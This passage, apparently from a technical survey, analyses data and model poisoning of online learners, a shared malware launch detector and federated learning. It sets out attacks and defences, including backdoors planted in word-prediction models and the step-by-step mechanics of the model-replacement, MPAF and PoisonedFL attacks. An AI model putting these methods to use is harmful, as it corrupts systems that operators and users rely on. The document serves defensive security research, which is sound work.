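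That last result differs from the running mean, where falling weights protect the detector, because the attacker arrives at a different time. Kloft and Laskov's detector learns from $n$ clean points before the first attack point arrives, so that point gets a weight of only $1/(n+1)$. Wang and Chaudhuri also started from a classifier trained on clean data, but they restarted the learning rate at its highest value. With their rapidly falling rate, the first step was 100 times as large as the hundredth. An attacker who poisons the first few examples therefore supplies a small fraction of the stream but a large fraction of the training weight. An operator who restarts the learning rate after each release may create the same opening.

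The experiments don't show how little poisoned data an attack needs. In one comparison of where the attacks fell, Wang and Chaudhuri allowed 40 to 160 of 400 examples to be altered, or 10% to 40%. The experiments also assume an attacker who can see future examples and rewrite other people's data, which makes the attacker far stronger than someone with a few fake accounts.

A follow-up paper, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019), gave the fully online attacker more realistic limits. This attacker knows only the data that has arrived so far and can add examples only at positions fixed in advance. The defences it tested worked well when the two classes were easy to separate, but even this weaker attacker could do serious damage when they were not.

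They also proved that limiting the size of each input is a weak defence by itself. A semi-online attacker, who adds poison at the end of the stream, can bring the parameters within a distance $\epsilon$ of any target using a number of examples that grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Each tenfold reduction in distance therefore takes the same number of extra examples. A tighter size limit makes each example less effective but discards honest data.

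This is consistent with the limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ because the poison arrives in one unbroken run, during which the attacker's share is 100% and no honest example pulls the parameters back. The same is true of the detector for which the attacker supplies every new point. Discarding large contributions or scaling them down by clipping limits the effect of each one, but not how many can arrive in a row. Some experiments on large language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

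### Attackers who plan ahead

Real attackers don't know what honest users will send next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much less effective this makes their attacks. They treated poisoning as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics used to steer aircraft and run chemical plants. The state is the current model together with the next honest data point, and the control is the change the attacker makes to that point. The attacker tries to minimize a total penalty, which grows with every change and for as long as the model is far from where the attacker wants it.

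One version of the attack works like this:

1. The attacker estimates what future data will look like from the data seen so far.
2. They plan the cheapest series of changes over the next several updates.
3. They make only the first change, observe the new model and plan again.

In a small test, the model tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, which lay at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. Over 500 updates, an attacker who did nothing scored 3,643 on the combined scale, where lower is better. An attacker who minimised only the current step's score did slightly better, at 3,372. The planning attacker scored 1,265, and a version that used reinforcement learning to work out a strategy in advance scored 1,267. Both were within 1% of the 1,256 scored by an ideal attacker who knew all the future data.

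Zhang and colleagues found much the same on ten real datasets. On seven, the attacker planned 80 updates ahead and matched the ideal attacker. On the other three, limits on computing time cut the plan to 20 updates, and the attacker did less well. The attacker also had 1,000 honest examples to study beforehand, which a normal user of the service could probably collect.

They also prove a limit on how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has to estimate the data, and this limit shrinks as the estimate improves. With the settings they used in these tests, though, the limit is below the largest possible loss of effectiveness only if the estimate is within about 1% of the truth, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

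The attackers that planned ahead made large changes early, despite the high penalty, and then needed only small ones to hold the model in place. An operator who looks for a steady series of small changes could miss that pattern, although the early burst should be easier to spot. Planning doesn't help against the running mean, because the best single step is always a point on the edge of the ball. It helps in Zhang and colleagues' test because larger changes carry a larger penalty, so the attacker has to decide when to make them.

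This work does not account for the attacker's share of the data. Its attacker can alter every data point on its way to the model, which fits somebody who has broken into the data pipeline. Somebody with ten accounts out of a million would also plan ahead, but honest contributions would work against each step.

### Certificates

An experiment can show that a particular attack fails, but a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proved upper limit on the harm from any attack that follows stated rules. Kloft and Laskov's limit for a running mean is an example. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for certifying systems that update after each data point. It assumes an attacker who sees the model's whole history and uses it to choose each poisoned point, but who controls only a fixed fraction of the points.

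The method uses a function $V$ that gives every possible state of the model a score. Over a long period the rises and falls in the score cancel out, so its average change is zero. Adding the expected change in the score to the attacker's objective therefore leaves the long-run average of the objective the same. And that average can't be larger than the worst single case:

$$\text{average harm} \le \max_{\theta,\,z}\left[\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta)\right]$$

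- $\theta$ is the model's current list of parameters.
- $z$ is the point that the attacker chooses.
- $\theta'$ is the model after the next update, which depends on whether that update uses the attacker's point or an honest one.
- $\ell(\theta)$ is the harm that the model does in state $\theta$.

Any $V$ gives a valid limit, but most give a uselessly high one, so a computer searches for a $V$ that makes it low.

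We can check this on the running mean by taking the shift $D$ as the harm and letting $V = nD/(1-\nu)$. The push and pull worked out earlier imply that the expected change in $V$ is at most $\nu/(1-\nu) - D$. Adding the harm $D$ to this bound gives $\nu/(1-\nu)$, which matches Kloft and Laskov's limit.

The search gets hard for anything more complicated, and Bose and colleagues cover only small models. One application estimates the mean of 20-dimensional points, and the others use linear classifiers with 30 features. For images, a large network that no longer learns reduces each picture to 30 numbers, and only the small classifier on top keeps learning. They treated ratings of chatbot answers the same way, with a linear model that predicts from 30 numbers how helpful or correct people would find an answer.

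Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for attackers who supply 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% of the data. They then attacked the image classifiers in three ways, including flipped labels, and the damage always stayed below the certified limit. The worst possible attack would do an amount of damage between what they observed and that limit. They also used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters, and found that poor choices left a model much easier to attack.

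The certificates assume that honest data doesn't drift and that every new point has the same chance of being poisoned, so they don't cover an attacker who waits for a night when little honest data arrives. The image tests measured harm as the average loss over all honest inputs. A low limit on that average protects well against untargeted poisoning, but a targeted attack on one rare input might barely change it. An operator can instead use the method to calculate the harm on a narrower set of inputs.

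Bose and colleagues leave the study of deep networks that learn from human feedback to future work. The smallest Gboard model described earlier has 2.4 million parameters, about 80,000 times as many as these classifiers.

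## Measuring the risk in a shared anomaly detector

Formulas and certificates work for simple models whose contributors send points of a known kind. They don't suit the launch detector well, because each computer sends a table of hundreds of counts and no two tables look alike. Its builders at F-Secure instead measured the risk by experiment, adding false counts to tables that real computers had sent. The work was part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data.

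Kirichenko and colleagues reported the attacks in 2020. *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems* (Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko, 2020) describes tests of defences on a larger network, and Patel summarised those tests in 2021. The work is old and the model is only a table of counts, but the data came from real machines that differed from one another.

### How the detector scores a launch

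For a parent program A that starts a child program B, the detector calculates

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{n_{AB}/N}{(n_A/N)\,(n_B/N)} = \frac{n_{AB}\,N}{n_A\,n_B}$$

- $n_{AB}$ is the number of times A started B.
- $n_A$ is the number of times A started anything.
- $n_B$ is the number of times anything started B.
- $N$ is the total number of launches on all computers.

The working version also adds small constants to the counts.

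The score is the number of times A started B, divided by the number expected if programs started each other at random. Suppose the network records 20 million launches, A started other programs 100,000 times, and other programs started B 200,000 times. The expected number is then 1,000. If A started B only once, the score is 0.001, which is very suspicious. But if A and B have only 10 launches each, a single launch of B by A scores 200,000. The detector therefore flags a rare combination of two common programs, but not an unusual installer that starts its own unusual helper.

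To turn scores into alarms, the server ranks all launches by score. The top 90% go into category 1, meaning ordinary. The next 9% go into the second category, the next 0.9% into the third, and so on down to the most suspicious launches. The 2020 article numbers these categories 1, 10, 20, 30 and upwards, while the defence tests number them 1 to 10, so category 50 in the attack results is category 6 in the defence results.

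### One computer and one update

In the 2020 experiments, the attacker controlled one of the 247 computers and could send one false table. The attacker aimed to make a suspicious pair look routine in the next model, and had the current model but didn't know what the honest computers would report next.

The most direct attack raises the pair's own count. In the example above, a computer that falsely reports 1,000 launches of the pair raises the pair's score from 0.001 to about 0.99. That computer has supplied 0.005% of all reported launches but 99.9% of those for the pair.

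Kirichenko and colleagues used the current model to calculate the false count each attack would need, then tested the attacks on randomly chosen rare pairs. The calculated count worked in about half the trials, and in all of them when they added 20% to allow for changes in the honest data. If one of the two programs had only tens of thousands of launches, a few hundred or a few thousand false launches were enough. An addition of that size would not stand out in an average table of about 91,000 launches.

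Another attack lowered the counts of the parent and child programs by reporting negative numbers. It worked in 70% of trials that aimed for category 1 and 80% of those that aimed for category 20. A server can stop it completely by rejecting negative counts.

In the remaining attack, the attacker reports launches of many other odd pairs that score even lower than the target, so the target is no longer near the bottom of the ranking even though its count hasn't changed. With 9,047 false launches, one target moved from category 50 to category 30. Another moved from category 40 to category 10, but this took 345,466 false launches, which would stand out in an average table but not in the busiest computer's. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this attacker never submits the pair they intend to use, so an operator watching that pair's count would see no sign of the attack.

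The smaller attack added only 0.04% to the network's 22.5 million launches. But a target in category 50 is among the lowest-scoring 0.001%, so at most about 225 honest launches scored that low. The attacker therefore supplied more than 97% of the launches in that range.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest measuring how far the boundaries between categories move at each update. This check would probably catch the larger attack, which raised the density of very low scores about thirtyfold, but the smaller attack could be mistaken for concept drift.

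### Why medians fail on rarely reported pairs

The defence tests used 3,149 tables that computers sent on 16 September 2020. The simulated attackers used the previous day's model to plan their false counts. They targeted five pairs, all in category 6 or 7, each reported by between one and five honest computers. With no defence, a single attacker who raised a pair's count moved four of the five into category 1 and the fifth into category 2.

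Marchal and colleagues then replaced the sum with a median, which uses the middle of the reported counts, or a trimmed mean, which discards the largest counts and averages the rest. The median and a mean with 50% trimming both worked against one attacker, keeping the pairs in category 4 or 5, slightly less suspicious than before but still far from ordinary. With five attackers, both defences failed for every pair but one.

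| Pair (parent → child) | Honest computers reporting it | One attacker's share of reporters | Category with median | Five attackers' share of reporters | Category with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ngentask → WerFault | 1 | 50% | 5 | 83% | 1 |
| services → check_mk_agent | 2 | 33% | 5 | 71% | 1 |
| cmd → cabarc | 3 | 25% | 5 | 63% | 1 |
| KAPS → conhost | 4 | 20% | 5 | 56% | 1 |
| Teams → Outlook | 5 | 17% | 5 | 50% | 5 |

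A median resists poisoning as long as attackers are not in the majority among the computers that report a given pair. Five attackers are only 0.16% of the network but at least half of the computers reporting each pair in the table. Only the Teams pair resisted the attack, because five honest computers had also reported it. Marchal and colleagues note that one more attacker would have been enough to poison it. With ten attackers, all five pairs reached category 1.

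The published counts match a median that uses only the reporting computers and takes the lower of the two middle values when the number of reports is even. Taking the lower value probably protected the ngentask pair from the single attacker. The pair had one honest count and one false one, and the usual median, which averages the two, would have let much of the false count through.

An operator could include a zero in the median for every computer where the pair never appeared. Five attackers would then have no effect, but the median would be zero for any pair that fewer than half the computers report. Most pairs appeared on fewer than 10 of the 3,149 computers, so the model would lose nearly all the information it uses to tell rare launches apart, which is its whole purpose.

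Lighter trimming was even less effective. Each pair had at most six reports, so trimming 10% removed none of them and the false count always stayed in. Trimming 30% protected three of the five pairs from one attacker and none of them from five attackers.

No version of the median or trimmed mean fully protected against the attack that adds unrelated odd pairs, even with one attacker. Usually no other computer reports those pairs, so the median is the attacker's own number. With the median, all five targets fell to category 4, including one that had fallen only to category 5 under the ordinary sum.

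Marchal and colleagues expect the same weakness in most recommender systems and in most anomaly detectors that learn without labelled examples. They didn't test any others, but the argument extends beyond program launches to any case where the attacker can target a part of the model that few honest contributors supply data for, such as a product with three reviews.

### Equal weight for every computer

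In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues recommended scaling every table so that its entries add up to 1, which gives every computer the same weight. The later tests combined this scaling with 10% trimming, and the combination did badly. One attacker still got four of the five pairs into category 1 and the last into category 3.

The scaling limits each computer to 1/3,149 of the total weight but doesn't limit how much of its share a computer can give to one pair. An honest computer that saw the pair once among 91,000 launches gives that pair 1/91,000 of its share. An attacker who fills half a table with the pair gives it 1/2, about 45,000 times as much.

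Equal weights also reduce the influence of large honest tables, and Marchal and colleagues warn that this can make an attack easier and harder to notice. For the cabarc pair, the attacked count fell from about 2.7 million launches with the ordinary sum to about 40,000 with equal weights, but the count rose for two of the other pairs.

### The outlier detector

Marchal and colleagues also built a filter that discards suspicious tables before the server adds up the rest. It reduces each table to 18 numbers, two for each category from 2 to 10:

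- the fraction of the computer's launches that fall in the category
- the fraction that come from the single most frequent pair in the category

The filter fits an elliptical boundary around these numbers from tables that the researchers assumed to be honest, a method called an elliptic envelope. It then flags any table whose numbers fall outside it. This requires no examples of real attacks.

It works because honest computers have almost no launches in the suspicious categories. In one comparison, the most frequent category 6 pair typically made up about 0.001% of an honest table. After an attack that added 1,630 false launches, it made up between 1% and 10%.

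For each of the five target pairs, the researchers poisoned 1,000 tables by raising the pair's count, and the filter caught all of them. It also caught every table when they added unrelated pairs instead. When they divided the first attack among 5, 10, 20 or 50 computers, the filter missed only one false table, which was among 50 aimed at the cabarc pair.

Dividing the attack among computers helped so little because each computer's share was still unusually large. The Teams pair needed about 14,500 false launches, or 290 from each of 50 computers. In a table of 91,000 launches, 290 is 0.3%, hundreds of times the typical level for an honest computer. The tests stopped at 50 computers, so they don't show how many an attacker would need to get past the filter.

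The researchers compared their filter with AUROR, an earlier defence that divides the computers into two groups for each number and treats the smaller as suspect. AUROR caught between 87% and 100% of the tables with a raised count, depending on the pair, and between 66% and 96% of those with unrelated launches. For two of the pairs, it caught only seven or eight of the 50 computers that shared an attack.

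This comparison probably puts AUROR at a disadvantage, because its designers built it for neural networks and tested it with 10% to 30% of contributors attacking, while 50 computers were 1.6% of this network. AUROR's false alarm figures also seem inconsistent. Marchal and colleagues report a rate of 0.3% on 18,736 tables from one week, or about 56 tables, but they also report that it flagged 568 honest tables on a single day of that week. One number may be a misprint, or AUROR's groups may have come out differently on the larger set.

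The new filter's good results also call for some caution, because its designers tested it themselves. They chose the 18 numbers after studying how their own attacks changed a table, then tested the filter on the same kinds of attack. No simulated attacker knew the 18 numbers and tried to keep them normal. The numbers are also proportions, so false launches are less visible in the table of a very busy machine, and the published results do not separate tables by size.

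The filter's sensitivity matters as well. The researchers set it by choosing what fraction of the training tables to treat as abnormal:

| Setting | Honest tables flagged in one week | Where the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | Attacks on one pair's count, by one computer or several |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Attacks with unrelated launches, and the three-month deployment |

The perfect result against attacks on a single count therefore comes from a setting that discards about 60 times as many honest tables as the one in the deployment. In a smaller trial with tables from April 2020, the deployment's less sensitive setting missed 23 of 4,500 tables poisoned with nine different attacks. A 1% setting looks like a better compromise, since it missed none and flagged 3 of 500 honest tables.

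Marchal and colleagues argue that a filter has to catch every poisoned table if the attacker can choose which computer to use. Even a miss rate of 0.5% leaves a risk, because an attacker who knows which kinds of table get through can use one of those.

### What each defence cost

A defence can also damage the model when nobody is attacking. To measure this, the researchers rebuilt the model from honest tables with each defence in place and counted how many categories each pair moved. They included pairs that either version of the model placed in the two most ordinary categories.

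| Defence | Pairs protected from one attacker who raised the count | Pairs protected from five attackers | Average change in category with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.92 |
| Mean with 30% trimming | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.96 |
| Mean with 50% trimming | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1.13 |
| Equal weights with 10% trimming | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.75 |
| AUROR | Caught 87% to 100% of false tables | Caught 2 to 5 of the 5 false tables | 0.26 |
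| Elliptic envelope | Caught all false tables | Caught all 5 false tables | 0.14 |

Here "protected" means the pair stayed in category 4 or above. With the median or 50% trimming, some pairs moved by up to five categories, so a defence could make a suspicious launch look ordinary even with no attacker. The elliptic envelope changed the model least, although it discarded 241 of the 3,149 honest tables.

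Patel concludes that medians, trimming and equal weights "are not worth using in practice" for this model. The security results support that better than the measurements of how far each version strays from the original model. F-Secure had tuned and tested the original with sums, and a filter keeps the sum and removes a few tables, so it was likely to stay close. The tests didn't measure how many real intrusions each version would miss or how many false alarms it would raise, and a median-based model with its own tuning might do better than these results suggest.

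An operator could also compare each computer's table with its own earlier ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on one computer with 93,423 launches. Adding 13,683 or 145,920 false launches was easy to see, but adding a few hundred was not. The comparison also gives no protection against a computer that reported false data from its first day. The later study left this method out because storing a history for every computer would take too many resources in a large network that retrains often.

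### Three months in use

The researchers ran the elliptic envelope filter on an experimental version of the launch detector from 5 July to 5 October 2020. The server received more than 40,000 tables a day and rebuilt the model daily. The researchers trained the filter only once, on a week of tables from June.

The filter discarded about 40 tables on an average day, with a daily range of roughly 20 to 80. At the more sensitive setting, it would have discarded about 2,400 a day if the September rate had held. The discarded tables were slightly smaller than average and contained between 0.02% and 0.15% of each day's launches, so the model lost very little data.

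The rate varied more in July and early August, perhaps because people were on holiday, but it didn't rise over the three months. Marchal and colleagues take this as a sign that concept drift doesn't affect the filter. That is fair for false alarms over one summer, but the result doesn't show whether the filter would still have caught an attack in October, because they expected no attacks during the three months and don't report adding any.

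Most of the flagged tables came from computers that the filter flagged only once. A few dozen computers came up between 10 and 45 times each, and the researchers looked into 20 of them:

| What they found | Computers |
|---|---|
| Servers running repeated maintenance tasks | 5 |
| Rare but harmless software that starts many programs | 4 |
| A new installation of the launch detector | 3 |
| Software installation, updates or troubleshooting | 3 |
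| Authorised break-in tests | 2 |
| Unusual work such as malware analysis | 1 |
| A fault that kept starting the same program | 1 |
| Nothing unusual | 1 |

Fifteen of the 20 computers were doing legitimate work that few others do. If their tables are discarded, the detector never learns their normal behavior and may keep raising alarms about them. The researchers suggest lists of permitted launches or a separate model for servers, though a separate model would draw on fewer computers, so any attacker among them would contribute a larger share of its data.

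The malware analyst and the people running break-in tests on two computers had launched hostile programs on purpose, but not to influence the model. If the server had included the tables from their computers, the detector would have rated some of the same launches as less suspicious on every other computer.

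## Measuring the risk from fake devices in federated learning

The launch detector's server can reject a negative count, but a dishonest device has much more freedom when it sends model updates. If the attacker only falsifies data, the normal training software still sets the number of passes over the data and the size of each step, so the update is roughly ordinary in size. An attacker who writes the update directly chooses the direction and size of the change to each parameter, and can choose again in the next round.

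### Replacing the model with one update

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how far one update can move an unclipped average. Suppose $K$ devices take part in a round with equal weight. The attacker controls one of them and has prepared a complete model, with parameters $x$, that the server should adopt. Federated averaging gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\left(\Delta_a + \sum_{\text{honest } k}\Delta_k\right)$$

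where $\Delta_a$ is the attacker's update. The attacker sends $\Delta_a = K(x - w_t)$. The server's division by $K$ cancels the attacker's multiplication by $K$, which leaves

$$w_{t+1} = x + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{honest } k}\Delta_k$$

Late in training, the honest updates point in different directions and mostly cancel out, so the new model is almost exactly $x$.

For example, if 1,000 devices take part and the attacker wants to move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53, the attacker sends +30 instead of +0.03. If the honest changes average +0.001, the parameter ends up at about 0.531, even though the attacker has only 0.1% of the weight in that round. Because $\nu$ measures the weight of updates but not their size, it is a poor measure of influence unless the server also limits the size of updates.

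The attacker's model has to work normally on most inputs, or somebody will notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore took the current model and trained it further on a mixture of normal and false examples. This form of targeted poisoning plants a behaviour known as a backdoor. They tried it on two tasks:

- In image recognition, 100 participants trained a model on small photographs, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall.
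- In word prediction, posts by 83,293 Reddit users stood in for typing on phones, with 100 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a particular word, such as a bank's name after "first credit card by".

In both tasks, the attacker multiplied its changes to the model by 100. After one such update, the model gave the attacker's answer on almost 100% of the chosen inputs, and its accuracy on the main task didn't fall. Training on the same kind of false data without scaling up the changes did not teach the model the attacker's answer in a single round.

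In word prediction, eight of the roughly 80,000 participants were enough to make the planted behaviour work 50% of the time on average over 100 rounds. Those eight would be selected only about once in total during that time. According to the paper, an attacker who could only falsify data would need at least 50 times as many participants. It gives the number as 400 in its introduction and as 2.5%, or about 2,000, in its results.

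The attacker doesn't need to know how many devices take part. They can raise the multiplier a little each round and check how well the planted behaviour works in the next model.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) points out that clipping stops the basic version of this attack. However, an attacker can respond by training a model so close to the current one that the scaled update stays under the clipping limit. The 2023 Gboard models used differential privacy, which limits each phone's influence, so a single huge update wouldn't have replaced them.

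### How often the attacker gets a turn

A device can only poison a round if the server picks it. If the server draws $K$ of $N$ devices at random and the attacker controls $A$ of them, the chance that a round includes at least one is very nearly

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^A$$

The table shows the results for 1,000,000 devices, with 1,000 drawn per round over 3,000 rounds, the length of the Gboard training run described earlier.

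| Attacker's devices | Rounds that include at least one | Average number of turns in 3,000 rounds | Chance of a turn in the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3 | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 30 | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 300 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | nearly 100% |

An attacker with ten devices has one selected in about one round out of 100, which adds up to about 30 times before training ends. A single device has a 95% chance of being selected at least once. The table assumes that all devices are equally likely to be selected, but emulated phones could probably be selected more often.

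Random selection gives much better protection against attacks that need several dishonest devices in the same round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a system with 100 devices, ten of which are drawn each round. To be 99% sure of having at least four dishonest devices in a round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100.

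They also calculate that an attack has a 0.001% chance of lasting five rounds in a row. That is correct for one particular device in five particular rounds. But an attacker with ten of the 100 devices doesn't need the same one each time, and has about a 13% chance of having at least one in each of the five rounds.

The last column of the table matters most for an operator who trains for days and then releases the result. A planted behaviour that fades after 20 rounds is useful to the attacker only if one of their devices is selected in the last 20 rounds before release. That would probably happen with 100 fake devices, but probably not with ten.

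### Two Sybils beside ten honest devices

Sybils can succeed without scaling up their updates if few honest devices have data on the target. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) used ten honest devices to train a model to recognise handwritten digits. Each device held examples of only one digit, so a single device had all the 1s. They then added one or two Sybils whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s.

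| | No Sybils | One Sybil | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybils' share of all clients | 0% | 9% | 17% |
| Sybils' share of clients with data on 1s | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 1s that the model read as 7s | 0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

The result follows the Sybils' share of clients with data on 1s much more closely than their share of all clients. Adding honest clients who held only other digits would have lowered the Sybils' overall share, but those clients could not have corrected the model on 1s. This division of the data is extreme, since most real phones hold a mixture, but a keyboard model could have a similar gap in honest data for a rare word or a small language.

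The same paper introduced a defence called FoolsGold. It relies on Sybils with a shared goal sending updates that point in similar directions, while honest devices with different data send more varied ones. The server adds up each device's past updates and measures the angle between every pair of totals, counting the parameters that most affect the model's output more heavily. If two devices' totals point in nearly the same direction, the server gives both devices less weight.

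Fung and colleagues chose angles over distances because a Sybil can easily change the length of its update, but changing the direction weakens the attack. FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of how many attackers there are. In their tests on four datasets, it reduced the effect of mislabelled data and backdoors.

FoolsGold compares updates, so the server has to see each one, which secure aggregation prevents. Each class must also appear in the data of at least one honest device, because otherwise the server has nothing to compare with the Sybils' updates for that class. Comparing updates also doesn't expose a lone attacker, since there is no second attacker whose updates resemble its own. *XFED* (2026), which tested its own attack against several defences, found FoolsGold "very unreliable" because it did badly against a few attackers and better against many. FoolsGold can also penalise honest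 devices that have similar data, and another attack from 2026 made it do so.

### Fake devices with no data

Most earlier attacks on overall accuracy needed real data or honest devices' updates, which an emulated phone doesn't have. The MPAF attack, which Cao and Gong introduced, needs only the current model. The attacker generates a useless model with random parameters $w'$, and every fake device sends

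$$\Delta = \lambda(w' - w_t)$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number, by default one million. The fakes all pull towards the same useless model in every round.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine devices and expressed the number of fakes as a percentage of those. With plain averaging, 1% was enough to reduce the model to random guessing on all three of their datasets, because the fakes pushed its parameters far past $w'$. On the handwritten digits, ten fakes moved the model about 99 times the distance to $w'$ in a single round. An operator who tests a model before release would almost certainly notice the damage.

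MPAF still worked when the server took a trimmed mean of each parameter, discarding the highest and lowest values. The simulated server was given the exact number of fake devices and trimmed accordingly. On Purchase, a dataset about shopping habits, MPAF reduced accuracy by 32% with 10% fakes and by 49% with 25%. Two simpler attacks, one using random noise and the other reversing the model's last change, reduced it by at most 4% with 10% fakes.

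Adding clipping to the trimmed mean helped only partly. On pictures of clothing, the best accuracy the server could get by adjusting the clipping limit was 0.68 under attack, compared with 0.85 without an attack or clipping. A tight limit reduced the fake devices' influence but also shrank honest updates, so the model learned less.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found a weakness in the MPAF attack and made a stronger one called PoisonedFL. In MPAF, a fake device's update reversed direction on more than 35% of parameters from one round to the next, so the updates partly cancelled each other out.

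PoisonedFL avoids this as follows:

1. Before the attack starts, the attacker randomly chooses a direction, up or down, for each parameter and keeps it for the whole of training.
2. In each round, the attacker compares the last two models to estimate how much honest devices are changing each parameter, and gives the fake changes similar relative sizes.
3. The attacker sets the overall size in proportion to how far the model moved in the previous round.
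4. The attacker checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out every fake update, about half of the parameters would match by chance. If the match is no better than that, the attacker reduces the size by 30%.

The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the server uses. In the main tests, Xie and colleagues added 240 fakes to 1,200 genuine devices, and the server picked 10% of all devices in each round. These are the error rates on Purchase:

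| How the server combines updates | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.7% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Clipping | 8.3% | 26.0% | 70.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 8.4% | 35.1% | 53.9% |
| Median | 16.7% | 37.3% | 70.5% |
| Multi-Krum, which keeps updates that lie close to others | 11.1% | 12.1% | 73.6% |
| FLAME, another filter | 12.3% | 12.0% | 28.1% |

Small malicious changes that get past a defence add up when they all move the model in the same direction. Across five datasets and nine ways of combining devices' updates, the PoisonedFL attack left the model no better, or barely better, than guessing in 29 of 45 cases.

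Xie and colleagues also varied the number of fakes from 1% to 20% of the number of genuine devices in tests on a set of small photographs. At 5%, or 60 fakes, PoisonedFL still defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The fraction of devices picked per round made almost no difference, and Cao and Gong found the same for MPAF. This fits the sampling calculation for large groups of attackers, since a smaller random sample has about the same proportion of fakes on average.

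### The dispute over realistic shares

Many experiments assume that attackers control about a fifth of the devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this share is far too high to be realistic. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Two of the paper's four researchers worked at Google, so they knew a real system well but also had some stake in the conclusion.

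They tested much smaller shares of compromised devices against an unprotected average. The table gives the model's accuracy:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of devices send updates trained on false data | 0.01% of devices write their own updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

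Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust", but the last column of the table doesn't support that well. On FEMNIST, one dishonest device in 10,000 reduced accuracy by ten percentage points. Devices that could only falsify data reduced it by a fifth as much, even when there were ten times as many of them. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With protection such as clipping, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

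Cao and Gong reply that the argument covers only compromised devices. An attacker who takes over somebody's phone must get past its security software or pay for access to one that is already infected, while an emulated phone requires neither. They also object that a system isn't secure just because the server rarely picks attackers' devices. Honest updates may erase the effects of an early attack, but an attacker's device picked near the end of training can still do serious damage.

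Mozaffari and colleagues place MPAF at the end of the range of attacks where the attacker has the least knowledge and ability. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also cites Sybils and botnets to justify its default of 10% malicious devices. But its simulation has only 50 devices, so five are malicious by default.

The cost per device settles only half of the question, because the number of fakes needed depends on how many honest devices there are. At 5% of the genuine devices, as in the PoisonedFL test, an attacker would need:

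- 60 fakes against the 1,200 devices in the simulation
- 1,000 against a new app with 20,000 users
- about 210,000 against the 4.21 million devices behind the Gboard model for Spain

Cao and Gong call fake devices cheap but give no price. Their experiments and those of Xie and colleagues were simulations, so they don't show whether hundreds of thousands of emulated phones could get past a check like Google's remote attestation. Shejwalkar and colleagues are probably right about the largest systems, as long as they limit the size of updates. In a small system with open registration, it seems quite plausible that 5% or more of the devices could be fake.

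Without such a limit, the dispute over shares hardly matters, because one device that takes part once can replace the model. Chen and colleagues list nine industry federated learning platforms, seven of which offer no explicit protection against poisoning. Most combine updates by plain averaging. However, companies that use these software packages may add their own protection.

Newer experiments still don't test attackers who control less than 1% of devices. *XFED* simulates 10,000 devices with 100 picked per round, which is closer to a real system than most, but its attackers control between 1% and 30% of the devices. Chen and colleagues also start at 1%, which in their system of 100 devices is a single attacker. For smaller shares, the best evidence here is still the results from 2018 and 2021.

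Chen and colleagues do make other conditions more realistic. Their server picks devices at random, the devices have uneven data and different speeds, and some lose their connection. They retested six backdoor attacks and measured success over the last 10% of rounds, because success in the final round alone can be high by chance.

Several of the attacks worked almost every time under ideal conditions, but under realistic ones the results varied a lot by dataset. Several attacks still did well on photographs and text, but most did poorly on a set of hospital records. Adding attackers didn't always make an attack stronger. One attack on Purchase data succeeded at a particular share of attackers, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at that same share, which would have exposed the attack.

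They also excluded scaled-up updates because they found that scaling can visibly damage normal accuracy, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such damage in their single-round tests. Experiments that exclude scaling, the attack clipping is meant to stop, offer little reassurance to an operator who doesn't clip updates.

### How long planted behaviour lasts

After the attacker leaves, honest devices keep training the model and may overwrite what the attacker planted. Every honest point pulls the running mean back, but honest training of a neural network mostly corrects the parameters that affect its output on honest data, so a planted behaviour can survive in the other parameters.

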